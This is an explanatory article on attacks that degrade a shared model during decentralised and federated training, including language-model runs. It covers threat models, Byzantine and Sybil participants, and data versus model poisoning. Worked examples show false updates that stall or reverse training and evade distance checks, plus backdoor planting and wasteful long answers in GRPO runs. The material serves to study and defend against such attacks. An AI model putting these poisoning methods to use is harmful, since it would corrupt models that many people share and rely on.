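# Attacks on decentralised training and the aim of degrading the shared model

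## Training a model with participants who cannot be checked

In decentralised training, many independent participants, instead of one company with one data centre, share the work of learning a single machine-learning model's parameters. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large language model has billions of them. The participants may be phones that each hold their owner's data, or strangers who each lend a few GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation. Because they all contribute to one global model, a dishonest participant can corrupt it for everybody during training. The simplest aim of such an attack is untargeted degradation, which means making the model worse in general rather than causing a particular error.

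Such open runs have reached a practical size. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter language model that participants trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens (fragments of text). The run had no approved list of participants and rewarded them for the computing power they contributed. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports on Pluralis-8B, a model of 8.6 billion parameters. Over 40 days, 330 outside machines, most of them with consumer GPUs, helped train it alongside a small set that the operator ran.

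### One round of training

Training starts from the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the model is on some examples. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, giving how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Moving every parameter a small amount in the direction opposite to its entry's sign therefore lowers the loss. The learning rate sets how small the move is.

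*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) describes the standard way of sharing this work among n participants and one server. A round goes as follows.

1. The server sends the current parameters, xₜ, to every participant.
2. Participant i draws a sample of data and computes the gradient of the loss on that sample, gᵢ.
3. The participant sends gᵢ to the server. This is its update.
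4. The server combines the updates with an aggregation rule, usually the plain average, and takes one step.

With the average as the rule, the new parameters are

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γ · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

where γ is the learning rate. The next round begins from xₜ₊₁.

A toy model has one parameter, x = 5, and the loss (x − 3)², which is 4 at that point. The true gradient is 2(x − 3) = 4. Three participants, each with a slightly different sample, might report 3.7, 4.4 and 3.9. Their errors cancel, so the average is 4.0, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the parameter moves to 4.6 and the loss drops to 2.56. Averaging helps because, if the participants' errors are independent, the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of participants. This also depends on every participant trying to estimate the same gradient.

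Sending a full gradient after every step is too slow over home internet connections, so in large runs each participant takes many steps alone before sharing an update. In Covenant-72B, each participant took 30 steps on its own portion of the data, subtracted its new parameters from the old ones, compressed the difference more than 146-fold and shared it. The average of these differences was then used in place of a gradient. If the step size applied to this average is 1, as it was for most of the run, and compression loses nothing, the new global model is the average of the locally trained models. The formula has the same form whether an update is a gradient or a difference in parameters.

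### What each participant sees and sends

Federated learning is the best-known arrangement with a server. The data stay where they were produced, such as in a hospital's records or on a phone, and participants send only updates to the server. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) describes a typical round, in which the server picks some eligible devices, sends them the current model and a training program, collects their updates and applies the combined result. A participant can see its own data and, whenever the server picks it, the whole global model, but not other participants' updates. The server receives the updates without the data, and in some systems a cryptographic protocol called secure aggregation reveals only the sum of the updates to it.

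Covenant-72B used the same arithmetic without an averaging server. Participants uploaded their updates to cloud storage, where, unlike in the server arrangement, all the others could see them. A validator chose which updates would count in the round, and every participant then downloaded those updates and computed the same average itself.

A peer-to-peer network has no central server. Each participant keeps its own copy of the model, takes a gradient step on its own data, then exchanges copies with a few neighbours and averages their parameters with its own. No single global model exists during training. The copies gradually converge as the averaging spreads through the network, and the global model is the one they settle on. According to the survey, somebody still has to choose the model and the algorithm and debug them, so a network without a server may still depend on a central authority.

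Peer-to-peer training and the server arrangement usually require every participant to hold the whole model, which a single consumer GPU cannot do once the model is large enough. Pipeline parallelism avoids this by splitting the model into stages, each a run of consecutive layers, and giving each participant one stage. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) describes what passes between the stages. On the forward pass, a participant receives the output of the previous stage (the activations), applies its own layers and passes on the result, until the last stage computes the loss. On the backward pass, it receives the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. From this it computes the gradient for its own parameters, which it keeps, and the gradient with respect to its input, which it sends to the previous stage. Other participants use its messages directly in their own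 computations, without averaging them first.

Usually several participants hold copies of the same stage, which must be kept synchronised. Agora therefore had two channels. In one, machines called trainers, which held no parameters, carried activations and gradients between stages. In the other, a rotating 5 per cent of each stage's parameters was averaged across its holders every 20 steps. No outside contributor had the complete model, but the operator, Pluralis Research, could presumably have assembled it, because it ran the first and last of the seven stages, did all the averaging on its own machines and saved checkpoints of the stages. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run depended on particular Pluralis machines and was not yet fully decentralised.

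### What it means to have no trusted central verifier

A trusted central verifier would be a party that all participants rely on and that can check whether each of them computed its contribution honestly. A run can easily have a party with only one of these properties. Blanchard and colleagues assume that their server is reliable, meaning that it adds correctly and follows the protocol, but it receives only n long lists of numbers. The lists don't record which examples produced them, and honest lists differ anyway because the participants drew different samples. The server can therefore average the lists correctly without detecting that one is invented.

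The classical way to tolerate faulty machines in a distributed system is state machine replication, in which every machine carries out every step so that the sound machines can mask the faulty ones. Blanchard and colleagues consider two ways of applying this to training and find that neither works. In the first, the participants agree on a sample of data and all compute the update from it. Every machine then does the same heavy computation, which would "defeat the entire purpose of distributing the work". In the second, the participants agree on an update that somebody has proposed, but they cannot check that the proposer, who may be dishonest, computed it correctly on real data.

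Repeating each piece of work only once would use fewer resources, but still half of a system's total, according to Dolatabadi and colleagues.

How difficult it is to check participants depends on the arrangement. In federated learning, the server cannot repeat a participant's computation because the data never leave the device. Secure aggregation makes checking harder still. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* lists among the limitations of secure aggregation that it cannot enforce well-formed inputs. In Covenant-72B, the organisers prepared the training text and assigned portions of it to the participants, so a checker could in principle have redone anyone's work. The main obstacle was the amount of computation required, which better methods can reduce. The validator in that run scored a sample of the updates instead of recomputing them.

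Even a perfect check on the computation would not show that the data were genuine. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) considers a participant who fabricates a dataset and then follows the protocol exactly. This participant can hand over the entire dataset and prove that every calculation was correct. In a field with no clear ground truth, such as deciding which posts are abusive, the participant can also claim that the data express a sincere opinion, and discarding them as outliers may mean discarding a minority's view.

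### Byzantine participants

Researchers who want guarantees without a verifier generally assume that the participants they cannot check may send anything. Such participants are called Byzantine, after a problem posed by Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in which a commanding general's loyal lieutenants must all obey the same order even though some of the generals may be traitors.

A Byzantine participant need not be malicious. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (Bouhata, Moumen and colleagues, 2022) includes components that misbehave because of a temporary malfunction, and to the server, a GPU with corrupted memory can look the same as a saboteur. For their proofs, however, Blanchard and colleagues assume that Byzantine participants know the aggregation rule and every update the others propose, and that they can work together. If the server simply averages the updates,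 one such participant can prevent the model from ever converging.

A defence proved under such a strong assumption also holds against any weaker attacker, as long as the proof's other conditions are met. However, Farhadkhani and colleagues report the objection that arbitrary gradients are an implausible threat when trusted organisations own the participating machines. That objection seems fair for a consortium of hospitals, but it is much weaker for a run like Pluralis-8B, which machines joined 669 times and left 607 times and where the operator had no privileged access to the contributors' hardware.

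### What an attacker controls and knows

Many attackers are weaker than the all-powerful Byzantine participant but more capable than a single broken phone, and results about one kind of attacker do not automatically apply to another. A threat model is a statement of which attacker a result concerns.

The most familiar entry in it is the share of participants that the attacker controls. Blanchard and colleagues' aggregation rule, Krum, has a guarantee only if 2f + 2 < n, where f is the number of Byzantine participants and n is the total. With 100 participants, that allows 48. In a pipeline, the share has to be counted separately for each stage, and Dolatabadi and colleagues assume that attackers make up less than half of each one. This is stricter than limiting attackers to less than half of all participants. If 160 participants are spread evenly over eight stages, ten attackers are 6 per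 cent of the total but half of a stage if they are all in the same one. Whether they can get into the same stage depends on the admission procedure. Agora's procedure automatically assigned newcomers to whichever stages were short of machines.

A count of participants also omits how often each one takes part. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* notes that one phone among hundreds of millions may take part in only one round, whereas an organisation in a small consortium is likely to take part in nearly every round and can adjust its attack as it watches the model change.

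An attacker that knows the other participants' updates can hide among them. *PoCQ* (2026), a paper on defending decentralised federated learning, distinguishes blind attackers from informed ones. A blind attacker has only its own update, and can add random noise to it or reverse its sign. An informed attacker receives all the honest updates of the round before writing its own. It can then push the model as far as possible while staying no farther from any honest update than the honest updates are from one another, so a test based on distance is unlikely to detect it.

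The plausibility of an informed attacker depends on which updates participants can see. When a federated server takes a plain average, a participant can recover last round's average by comparing two successive global models, but it has to guess this round's individual updates, perhaps from its own data. Covenant-72B's shared storage exposed the individual updates, though an attacker would have had to read them in time to submit its own. Assuming full knowledge is prudent when testing a defence, but it probably overstates the damage to expect in a federated system.

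Collusion can defeat a rule that withstands any attacker acting alone. For example, a server might pick the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues show that this rule tolerates one Byzantine participant but fails against two. One sends an update very far from the rest, which moves the centre of all the updates away from the honest group. The other sends an update at that displaced centre, and the server selects it. Colluders don't have to be present at the same time, since a participant in an early round can pass on what it learned to one that joins later.

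These counts all assume that each participant is a separate party. In a Sybil attack, one party registers under many identities. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* that without a logically centralised authority such attacks are always possible, except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions about how equal the parties' resources are and how well they coordinate. In a run that anyone may join, an attacker can therefore raise f by paying for more identities. Two earlier internet-scale runs, INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, admitted only approved participants, which limits the problem by bringing back an authority. Covenant-72B had no list of approved participants, but each participant was expected to bring at least eight high-end data-centre GPUs. This requirement makes false identities expensive only to the extent that somebody can confirm that the hardware exists and is doing the work.

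Attacks also differ in where the attacker interferes. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training examples, such as by changing their labels, and then computes the update honestly from them. In model poisoning, the attacker sends a false update directly, whatever the data. Every poisoned dataset leads to some update, so a model poisoner can achieve anything a data poisoner can. Whether the reverse holds is less clear. The federated learning survey conjectured, without a known proof, that model poisoning is strictly stronger. Farhadkhani and colleagues later proved an equivalence for one class of systems, in which each participant keeps a personal model beside the global one and the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys to get stuck in). If a participant in such a system can steer the global model to a target by sending false gradients that settle down over time,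 it can also bring the model as close as it likes to that target with a fabricated dataset. Neural network losses are not convex, so the theorem does not cover language model training.

Corrupting data requires no control over the training software, so more participants may be able to do it than can send false updates. Sending false updates lets the attacker respond to each round, which is why Farhadkhani and colleagues expect it to arouse suspicion more readily than corrupting data. A participant that holds only the middle layers of a pipeline has no dataset to corrupt. It can falsify only the activations and gradients it passes along and the weights it offers for averaging, all of which count as model poisoning.

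## How attacks during training differ from attacks on a finished model

Many familiar attacks on machine learning target models that have finished training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how researchers stuck black and white stickers on road signs so that a classifier misread them. In this kind of attack, called evasion, the attacker alters an input and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A dishonest participant in decentralised training alters the parameters instead, which causes errors later on other people's inputs.

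### The two problems in symbols

Let x stand for the parameters, as before, z for an input, y for the correct answer to it, and L(x; z, y) for the loss. In evasion, x is fixed. The attacker looks for a change δ to one input that solves

maximise L(x; z + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest change the attacker can afford. For an image, that might be a change too faint for a person to notice. For a spam email, it might be one that still leaves an advertisement worth sending. An attacker who has the parameters can find δ with the tool that training uses, the gradient, but taken with respect to the input. Training lowers the loss by moving x while z stays put, and evasion raises it by moving z while x stays put.

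A training-time attacker chooses m, all the messages it feeds into the run, whether these are updates, activations or training examples. The run turns them, together with everyone else's honest contributions, into final parameters x*(m). To degrade the model in general, the attacker solves

maximise the average of L(x*(m); z, y) over ordinary inputs, choosing among all m that it is able to send

An attack during training involves no input perturbation δ, because the attacker doesn't change the inputs on which the harm appears and usually doesn't know what they will be.

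The second problem is harder to solve. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, write the data poisoning version as a bilevel problem, one optimisation inside another. In the outer problem, the attacker picks poisoned examples that maximise the error on clean ones. In the inner problem, training picks the parameters that minimise the loss on the clean and poisoned examples together. To evaluate a set of poisoned examples, the attacker has to work out which parameters training on it would produce. Even if the attacker can only flip labels, finding the best set to flip is NP-hard. Nobody knows an efficient method that always works, so attackers use approximations.

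A participant who sends false updates has an easier task within a single round than someone attacking a finished model, because the step from xₜ to xₜ₊₁ is one line of arithmetic. Over thousands of rounds the task becomes hard again, because the final model also depends on what the honest participants send in response.

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) traces both kinds of attack to the failure of stationarity, the assumption that the training data and the later inputs come from the same distribution. Most learning methods rely on this assumption because it is the reason to expect that a model with a low loss in training will also have a low loss in use. An attacker can break it by changing either the later inputs or the training data.

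### A spam filter with two parameters

A spam filter with two parameters can illustrate both attacks. It counts the sales words and the work words in an email, multiplies each count by its parameter and adds the results to get a score. If the score is positive, it marks the email as spam. Suppose training has so far reached x = (1, −1), so sales words count towards spam and work words count against it. With these parameters, the filter classifies all four emails below correctly. The last column gives their scores after the training-time attack.

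| Email | Sales words, work words | Correct label | Score with x = (1, −1) | Score after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1 | spam | 2 | 4.0 |
| B | 2, 0 | spam | 2 | 2.0 |
| C | 1, 3 | legitimate | −2 | 4.0 |
| D | 0, 2 | legitimate | −2 | 2.0 |

In an evasion attack, a spammer adds three work words to email A to get it past the filter. The counts become (3, 4), the score drops to −1, and the filter delivers it. Barreno and colleagues call the published versions of this trick good word attacks. The parameters are still (1, −1), so the filter still stops B, delivers C and D, and would stop A without the extra words.

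For the training-time attack, suppose that four participants train the filter together and that each honest one holds the same four emails. They use the logistic loss, which is standard for two labels. Its gradient on one email is (p − y) · z, where y is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail, z is the pair of word counts, and p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)) is the filter's estimate of the probability of spam. The three honest participants each send the average gradient over their four emails, (−0.12, 0.12). The fourth participant, the attacker, sends (0, −80). The server averages the four updates, applies a learning rate of 0.1 and gets x = (1.01, 0.99).

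Work words now count towards spam. The filter still catches A and B, but it also blocks C, D and nearly every other email. Its accuracy on the four emails falls from 100 per cent to 50, although the attacker did not alter C or D.

The attacker could have sent the same update without lying about the gradient, by computing it on a fabricated email with 80 work words and the label "spam". The email's score is −80, so p is practically zero, and the gradient is (0 − 1) · (0, 80) = (0, −80). Nelson, Barreno and colleagues did much the same to a real filter, SpamBayes, which learned from its user's email. Their dictionary attack used messages containing a huge number of ordinary words. Once the filter had trained on these messages as spam, it treated the words as signs of spam. The attack made the filter useless even when the attacker supplied only 1 per cent of the training messages.

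*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) explains why a spammer might want a spam filter to block legitimate mail. Users who keep losing legitimate mail are likely to switch the filter off, and will then see the spam as well.

The false update in the example is crude. Any server that checked update sizes would detect −80 next to 0.12. Plain averaging includes the false update only because it sets no limit on the size of updates.

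### Harm, access and repair

An evasion attack mostly harms whoever relied on the model's answer to that one input, such as the person who receives email A. Some alterations can affect more than one input. Vassilev and colleagues describe universal perturbations, small changes that cause a misclassification when added to almost any image, and a sticker stays on a road sign after the attacker leaves. Even then, someone has to put the alteration in each input they want the model to misclassify. General degradation affects everyone who uses the global model, including the honest participants who helped train it.

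The damage can also outlast the attacker's participation, though perhaps not by much. If the fourth participant in the example leaves after its single false update and an honest one takes its place, the filter delivers email D again after about ten more rounds and email C after about fifteen, because the honest gradients pull the parameters back. Vassilev and colleagues report that most backdoors in federated learning also fade if the compromised participants don't take part regularly. An attacker who wants lasting damage therefore has to keep sending false updates, or send them so late that few honest rounds follow. Recovery is easy in the example because the loss is convex. With a neural network, honest training isn't guaranteed to bring the model back to where it would have gone without the attack.

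Access is probably the largest practical difference. An attacker only needs to be able to submit an input to attack a finished model. Having the parameters helps, but Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods can fool a classifier using only its answers, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries. Real attackers may not even need such methods. In one study of a commercial phishing-page detector, researchers went through 4,600 pages about which the image classifier had been uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimisation.

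A training-time attacker needs access to the training process, which is why Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to mount in the real world. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, a paper on a common type of classifier, notes that an attacker usually cannot reach an existing training database but may be able to contribute new data to it. Both points apply much less to an open decentralised run, which accepts updates from strangers by design, than to a company that trains a model by itself. Where every participant holds the whole model, a dishonest one also ends up with something close to the parameters that the strongest evasion attacks require.

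The two attacks call for different repairs. An evasion attack leaves the model unchanged, but the weakness it exploited remains. One of the better defences is adversarial training, in which the developer generates altered inputs during training and teaches the model to answer them correctly. This usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs somewhat and requires a good deal of computation. After a poisoning attack, if the operator knows when the false updates began, it can return to a checkpoint saved before then, though it loses the honest work done since. Otherwise, it can continue training with honest participants and hope that the damage wears off.

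Researchers also measure success differently. For evasion, they count how often the attacker finds a change within the limit ε that produces an error. A model can do badly on this and still have excellent accuracy on ordinary inputs, so a standard test set won't reveal the problem. For degradation, they measure how much worse the model does on ordinary inputs than it would have done without the attack. Vassilev and colleagues point out that standard performance metrics usually expose such attacks, because the drop is large. But a smaller drop could be mistaken for the effect of poor data or badly chosen settings, because few large runs have an attack-free copy for comparison.

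### Two meanings of "untargeted"

The word "untargeted" causes confusion because it means different things for the two kinds of attack. In evasion, an attack is targeted if the attacker chooses which wrong answer the model will give, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. For example, an attacker might pick one photograph of a cat and alter it so that a classifier labels it as anything but a cat. This attack is untargeted even though it involves a single chosen picture. In poisoning, "untargeted" usually means that the attacker wants the model to do worse on inputs in general, rather than on particular ones.

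Cinà and colleagues avoid the problem by classifying attacks in two ways. An attack is sample-specific if it targets chosen inputs, and sample-generic otherwise. It is error-specific if the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, and error-generic if any wrong answer will do. The altered cat photograph is sample-specific and error-generic. Untargeted degradation is sample-generic and usually error-generic too. With only two labels, as in the spam filter, the second distinction disappears because each email has just one wrong label.

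A defence against "untargeted attacks" may therefore be unrelated to attacks that degrade a global model. The quickest way to tell is to check whether the attack studied in the paper alters test inputs or training messages.

### How the taxonomies classify degradation

The distinction between attacks on training and attacks on a finished model goes back to a time before large neural networks were common. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, had in mind spam filters and intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for signs of a break-in. They classified attacks along three axes:

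- **Influence:** a causative attack alters training, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and probes or exploits what the system has learned.
- **Specificity:** an attack can be targeted at one input or a few, or indiscriminate. The paper treats this as a continuous scale.
- **Security violation:** an integrity attack gets intrusions past the detector. An availability attack causes so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes effectively unusable.

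Barreno and colleagues' 2010 paper kept the three axes but tied availability more closely to denial of service, usually through false alarms that block legitimate traffic or mail. It illustrated the axes' eight combinations with attacks on a spam filter. Huang and colleagues added a third kind of violation, privacy, in which attackers use a system's responses to learn confidential information. In these terms, untargeted degradation is a causative, indiscriminate availability attack.

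In Vassilev and colleagues' NIST taxonomy, the attacker's possible objectives are the same three kinds of violation. The taxonomy also classifies attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's capabilities and knowledge. The following grid crosses objective with stage for predictive models such as classifiers.

| Objective | During training | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Data poisoning and model poisoning that degrade the whole model | Energy-latency attacks, which make the model slow or costly to run |
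| Integrity | Poisoning aimed at a few chosen inputs, planting a backdoor | Evasion, triggering a backdoor |
| Privacy | Poisoning that makes it easier to infer facts about the training data later | Reconstructing training data, inferring what it contained, copying the model |

Few known attacks during training violate privacy. In 2022, Cinà and colleagues knew of no poisoning attack that did. In their NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues discuss privacy attacks only on released models, but they cite work in which an attacker poisons the data to estimate more accurately what share of the training set has some sensitive attribute.

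The older and newer schemes classify general degradation the same way but differ on some targeted attacks. Besides the dictionary attack, Nelson and colleagues devised a focused attack on SpamBayes, in which the attacker wants to block one particular email, such as an order sent to a business rival. The attacker guesses words that the email will contain and puts them in messages that the filter will learn from as spam. Barreno and colleagues class this as a targeted availability attack, since the victim loses legitimate mail. Cinà and colleagues count only indiscriminate poisoning as an availability violation and all targeted poisoning as an integrity violation.

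"Availability" is still an odd word for degrading a model. NIST defines an availability breakdown as a disruption of other users' timely and reliable access to a service, and a degraded model answers every query on time. The label fits best when the answers have become too poor to use. A model that is slightly worse than it should have been is still usable. Making it worse isn't quite an integrity violation either, because NIST's definition of that includes outputs that match the adversary's objective, and an attacker who wants only general damage has no particular outputs in mind.

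The NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues covers generative AI, which includes language models, separately from predictive AI. For the generative half, its index lists data poisoning under availability but model poisoning only under supply-chain attacks, in which a supplier delivers a corrupted model or component. That part of the index therefore has no obvious entry for a false update sent to a run like Covenant-72B. The closest match is the discussion of federated learning in the predictive half. Since June 2025, the report's publication record has noted an error on the page where this part of the index begins, so the gap may be an accident.

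### Attacks near the boundary

Backdoors involve both stages. According to Vassilev and colleagues, they are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test data. Suppose the spam filter had a third parameter, for a nonsense word that appears in no honest email. An attacker who drove that parameter to −100 during training would change nothing for A, B, C or D, but could later get any spam through the filter by adding the word. Sending that email looks like evasion, except that the attacker created the weakness instead of finding it.

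Huang and colleagues' formal model allows such a combination. It treats an attack as a game in which the defender picks a learning algorithm and the attacker picks two procedures, one that corrupts training data and one that corrupts later inputs. An exploratory attacker uses only the second, while a causative attacker may use both. Planting a backdoor changes the parameters, so it counts as a training-time attack. The attacker may then need only slight control over later inputs. In one experiment that Vassilev and colleagues cite, the trigger for a face recognition system was an object the person wore, such as sunglasses.

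Energy-latency attacks reduce a model's availability without interfering with its training. The attacker only needs to be able to query the finished model, and sends it inputs that take unusually large amounts of time or power to process. Barreno and colleagues described a hypothetical early version in 2010. Some spam filters analysed images in emails, which took much longer than reading text, so an attacker could have sent enough images to delay everyone's mail. The researchers observed that such attacks on learning systems were uncommon, and suspected that there were easier ways to deny service without interfering with training.

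An attacker can cause the same harm through training. Cinà and colleagues describe sponge poisoning, which makes a model slower to make predictions. The attack suits a dishonest contractor who trains a model for a customer. The customer will test the model's accuracy on delivery and reject it if accuracy is poor, but may not notice that it is slow. Energy-latency attacks and sponge poisoning both harm availability, but only sponge poisoning changes the parameters.

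In pipeline parallelism, an attacker can tamper with the activations that one participant passes to the next. This resembles evasion, because the next participant correctly applies its own layers to an altered input. Suppose the two-parameter filter is the last stage of a pipeline and gets its word counts from an earlier stage. Email B should arrive as (2, 0) with the label "spam", but the earlier stage sends (0, 80) instead. The last stage computes a score of −80 and, from that, a gradient of (0, −80).

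This is the same false update as in the earlier example, but an honest participant has now computed it, so checking that participant's arithmetic would reveal no error. If the pipeline had finished training and were only answering queries, the same false activation would let email B through and do no further damage. The tampering counts as a training-time attack only if a parameter update follows.

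A model that keeps learning after release has no clean break between training and use. An email sent to a filter that retrains on incoming mail is both an input to classify and a possible training example. Barreno and colleagues warned in 2006 that continuous training could make causative attacks easier, because the system's behaviour is supposed to change and an attacker can steer the change gradually. The real incidents that Vassilev and colleagues list are of this type. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations, and users corrupted it in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to mistrain Gmail's spam filter. In both cases the attackers could see a working model and adjust what they fed it. A participant who downloads the current global model at the start of each round can do the same.

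Huang and colleagues measured how much such an attacker gains by working slowly. They studied a detector of abnormal network traffic that was retrained every week. The attacker added growing amounts of junk traffic so that a later flood of traffic would look normal. When the junk grew by 5 or 15 per cent a week, the detector missed significantly more of the later attacks within a few weeks. At 1 or 2 per cent a week, the same damage took many weeks, but the attacker was harder to notice.

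## What it means to degrade a global model

The taxonomies classify untargeted degradation as an availability attack, but that classification doesn't define what makes one model worse than another. Papers on these attacks describe at least five aims, and an attacker can achieve some of them without the others.

### Five aims

Let A(x) be the accuracy of a model with parameters x, meaning the share of ordinary inputs that it answers correctly, and let F(x) be its average loss on those inputs. As before, m stands for everything the attacker sends and x*(m) for the final parameters. The attacker may want:

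- the lowest expected accuracy, which means choosing m to minimise A(x*(m));
- the highest loss, which means choosing m to maximise F(x*(m));
- no convergence, so that the parameters x₁, x₂, x₃, … never settle near any one point;
- convergence to a worse solution, so that the parameters do settle, but at a point where F is higher than where an honest run would have ended;
- delay, which means maximising the number of rounds before the model first reaches some set accuracy. Wasted computation is the same aim with GPU-hours in place of rounds.

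*CoSIFL* (Xie, Zhang and Yin, 2025) defines untargeted poisoning as minimising expected accuracy. *MPAF* (2022), which attacks federated learning with fake participants, likewise treats lower test accuracy as the sign of a stronger attack. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) sets a weaker goal, which is a final model that misclassifies a large portion of test inputs, without targeting any particular class. In *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), the attacker picks an accuracy in advance, such as 30 per cent on the image dataset CIFAR-10, and steers the model to it.

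Descriptions in terms of convergence vary more. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) calls attacks that keep the server from reaching good accuracy "convergence prevention". *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) says the same kind of attacker wants training to converge to an ineffective model. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) assumes that attackers want training to converge slowly or to a bad solution.

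### Reaching one aim without another

The toy model with the loss (x − 3)² is enough to show how several of these aims differ. It starts at x = 5 with a learning rate of 0.1. Three honest participants each send the exact gradient, 2(x − 3), a fourth participant is the attacker, and the server takes the plain average of what all four send. If all four were honest, the loss would fall from 4 to below 0.01 in 14 rounds.

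| What the attacker sends each round | What happens to x | What happens to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| −12 | Stays at 5 | Stays at 4 |
| 7.4 and −7.4 in turn | Ends up jumping between 2.9 and 3.1 | Ends up at 0.01 |
| −2 times the honest gradient | Approaches 3 slowly | Drops below 0.01 after 59 rounds |
| −5 times the honest gradient | Moves away from 3 | Grows by 21 per cent a round, without limit |

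An attacker who always sends −12 cancels the three honest gradients of 4. The run converges, so someone checking only whether the parameter had settled would see nothing wrong, but the model learns nothing. An attacker who alternates between 7.4 and −7.4 prevents convergence forever but does almost no harm. Sending −2 times the honest gradient only delays training, because the average still points the right way but is a quarter as long as it should be, while sending −5 times the honest gradient makes the average point the wrong way.

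The effect of an attack can depend on the server's aggregation rule as much as on the attacker. *Phocas* (2018) tested several rules against an attack that replaced 6 of 20 gradients with the negative sum of all the correct ones, multiplied by 10²⁰. Training slowed under Krum and converged to bad solutions under the trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values for each parameter before averaging.

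Loss can also change while accuracy stays the same. The spam filter with parameters (1, −1) gives its four emails scores of 2 or −2, for an average loss of 0.13. Shrinking the parameters to (0.01, −0.01) keeps the sign of every score, so accuracy stays at 100 per cent, but the scores are now close to zero, which means low confidence, and the loss rises to 0.68. With parameters (1, 1), the filter marks everything as spam, so accuracy is 50 per cent and the loss is 1.6. With (100, 100), accuracy is still 50 per cent, but the loss is 150.

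*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) reports a similar result for a neural network. Four of ten participants multiplied their gradients by −5, and an older defence did not detect them for five epochs (passes through the training data). When the attack began midway through training, the loss rose sharply within one epoch and accuracy was 10 per cent, the level of random guessing. When it began earlier, the parameters grew until the computer could no longer represent them as numbers.

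An attacker can waste other participants' computation without sending false gradients. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) studies decentralised runs of GRPO, a method in which a language model writes several answers to each prompt and learns from how they compare. Participants share these answers, so a dishonest participant can share needlessly long ones that take extra computation to process. The paper's defences check how probable an answer's text is or have another language model judge it. They worked against the other attacks but not this one, because long honest and long malicious answers look much the same. A cap on length would help, but the right cap differs from task to task.

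### What the usual measures miss

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, measure an attack's impact as accuracy lost:

impact = (highest accuracy in any round without the attack) − (highest accuracy in any round with it)

Using the highest accuracy makes sense if the server keeps the best version of the model. In the protocol that Baruch and colleagues describe, for example, the server tests the model after every round and returns the most accurate one at the end. But the formula ignores everything after the peak. Suppose an honest run reaches 85 per cent accuracy and stays there, while an attacked run reaches 84 and then falls to 10. The formula gives an impact of 1 point, while comparing the final models gives 75. The larger figure is the relevant one if phones start using each new version as soon as it arrives.

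Comparing only the final models misses harm from which the model has since recovered. In *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026), accuracy in one attacked run fell at first, then began to recover around round 30 and reached 60 to 70 per cent. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) found that a model could recover significantly within a few rounds if enough malicious participants dropped out.

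Some attacks lose their effect as training continues. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) tracked how often false updates pushed a parameter in the opposite direction from the round before. For one attack, this happened to about 10 per cent of the parameters during most of the first 1,000 rounds and to more than 40 per cent in the last 1,500 or so. The pushes increasingly cancelled out, and the final model was accurate. Anyone who used the model in the meantime still got bad answers, and adding up the lost accuracy over all rounds would include that harm.

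Any measure of lost accuracy requires comparison with a training run that wasn't attacked, which operators seldom have. In an example from Shejwalkar and colleagues, an attack reduces the accuracy of a provider's model to between 78 and 82 per cent when it could have reached 85, and the provider believes this is the best it can do.

Averages also hide harm to a small group. In *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (2022), the attacker interferes with network traffic instead of joining the run. On a text classification task, blocking the updates of five participants cut accuracy on one class from 87 to 17 per cent. If that class made up 2 per cent of all inputs and nothing else changed, overall accuracy would fall by only 1.4 points. Reporting accuracy for each class or group would expose the damage, but only if the affected group was among those measured.

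For language models, developers usually track validation loss, the average loss on text held out of training. It reflects small changes that accuracy would miss. Dolatabadi and colleagues used it to compare more than 75 attack setups on pipeline training, and found that their detector caught the attacks that raised the loss most, while weaker ones sometimes went undetected. Like accuracy, validation loss is an average, so it can hide harm to small groups. It can also rise when a model only becomes less confident, as with the parameters (0.01, −0.01), and it provides little information about behaviour that the validation text doesn't test.

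To measure delay, the evaluator counts the extra rounds the model takes to reach a set accuracy or loss. The count depends heavily on the threshold chosen. In the toy model, an attacker who always sends −6 makes x settle at 4, where the loss is 1. If the threshold is a loss of 1.5, the model reaches it after ten rounds instead of three, a delay of seven rounds. If the threshold is 0.5, the model never reaches it and the delay is infinite. Counting rounds also misses attacks that make each round longer, such as sharing needlessly long answers. For those, the operator has to count hours or GPU time.

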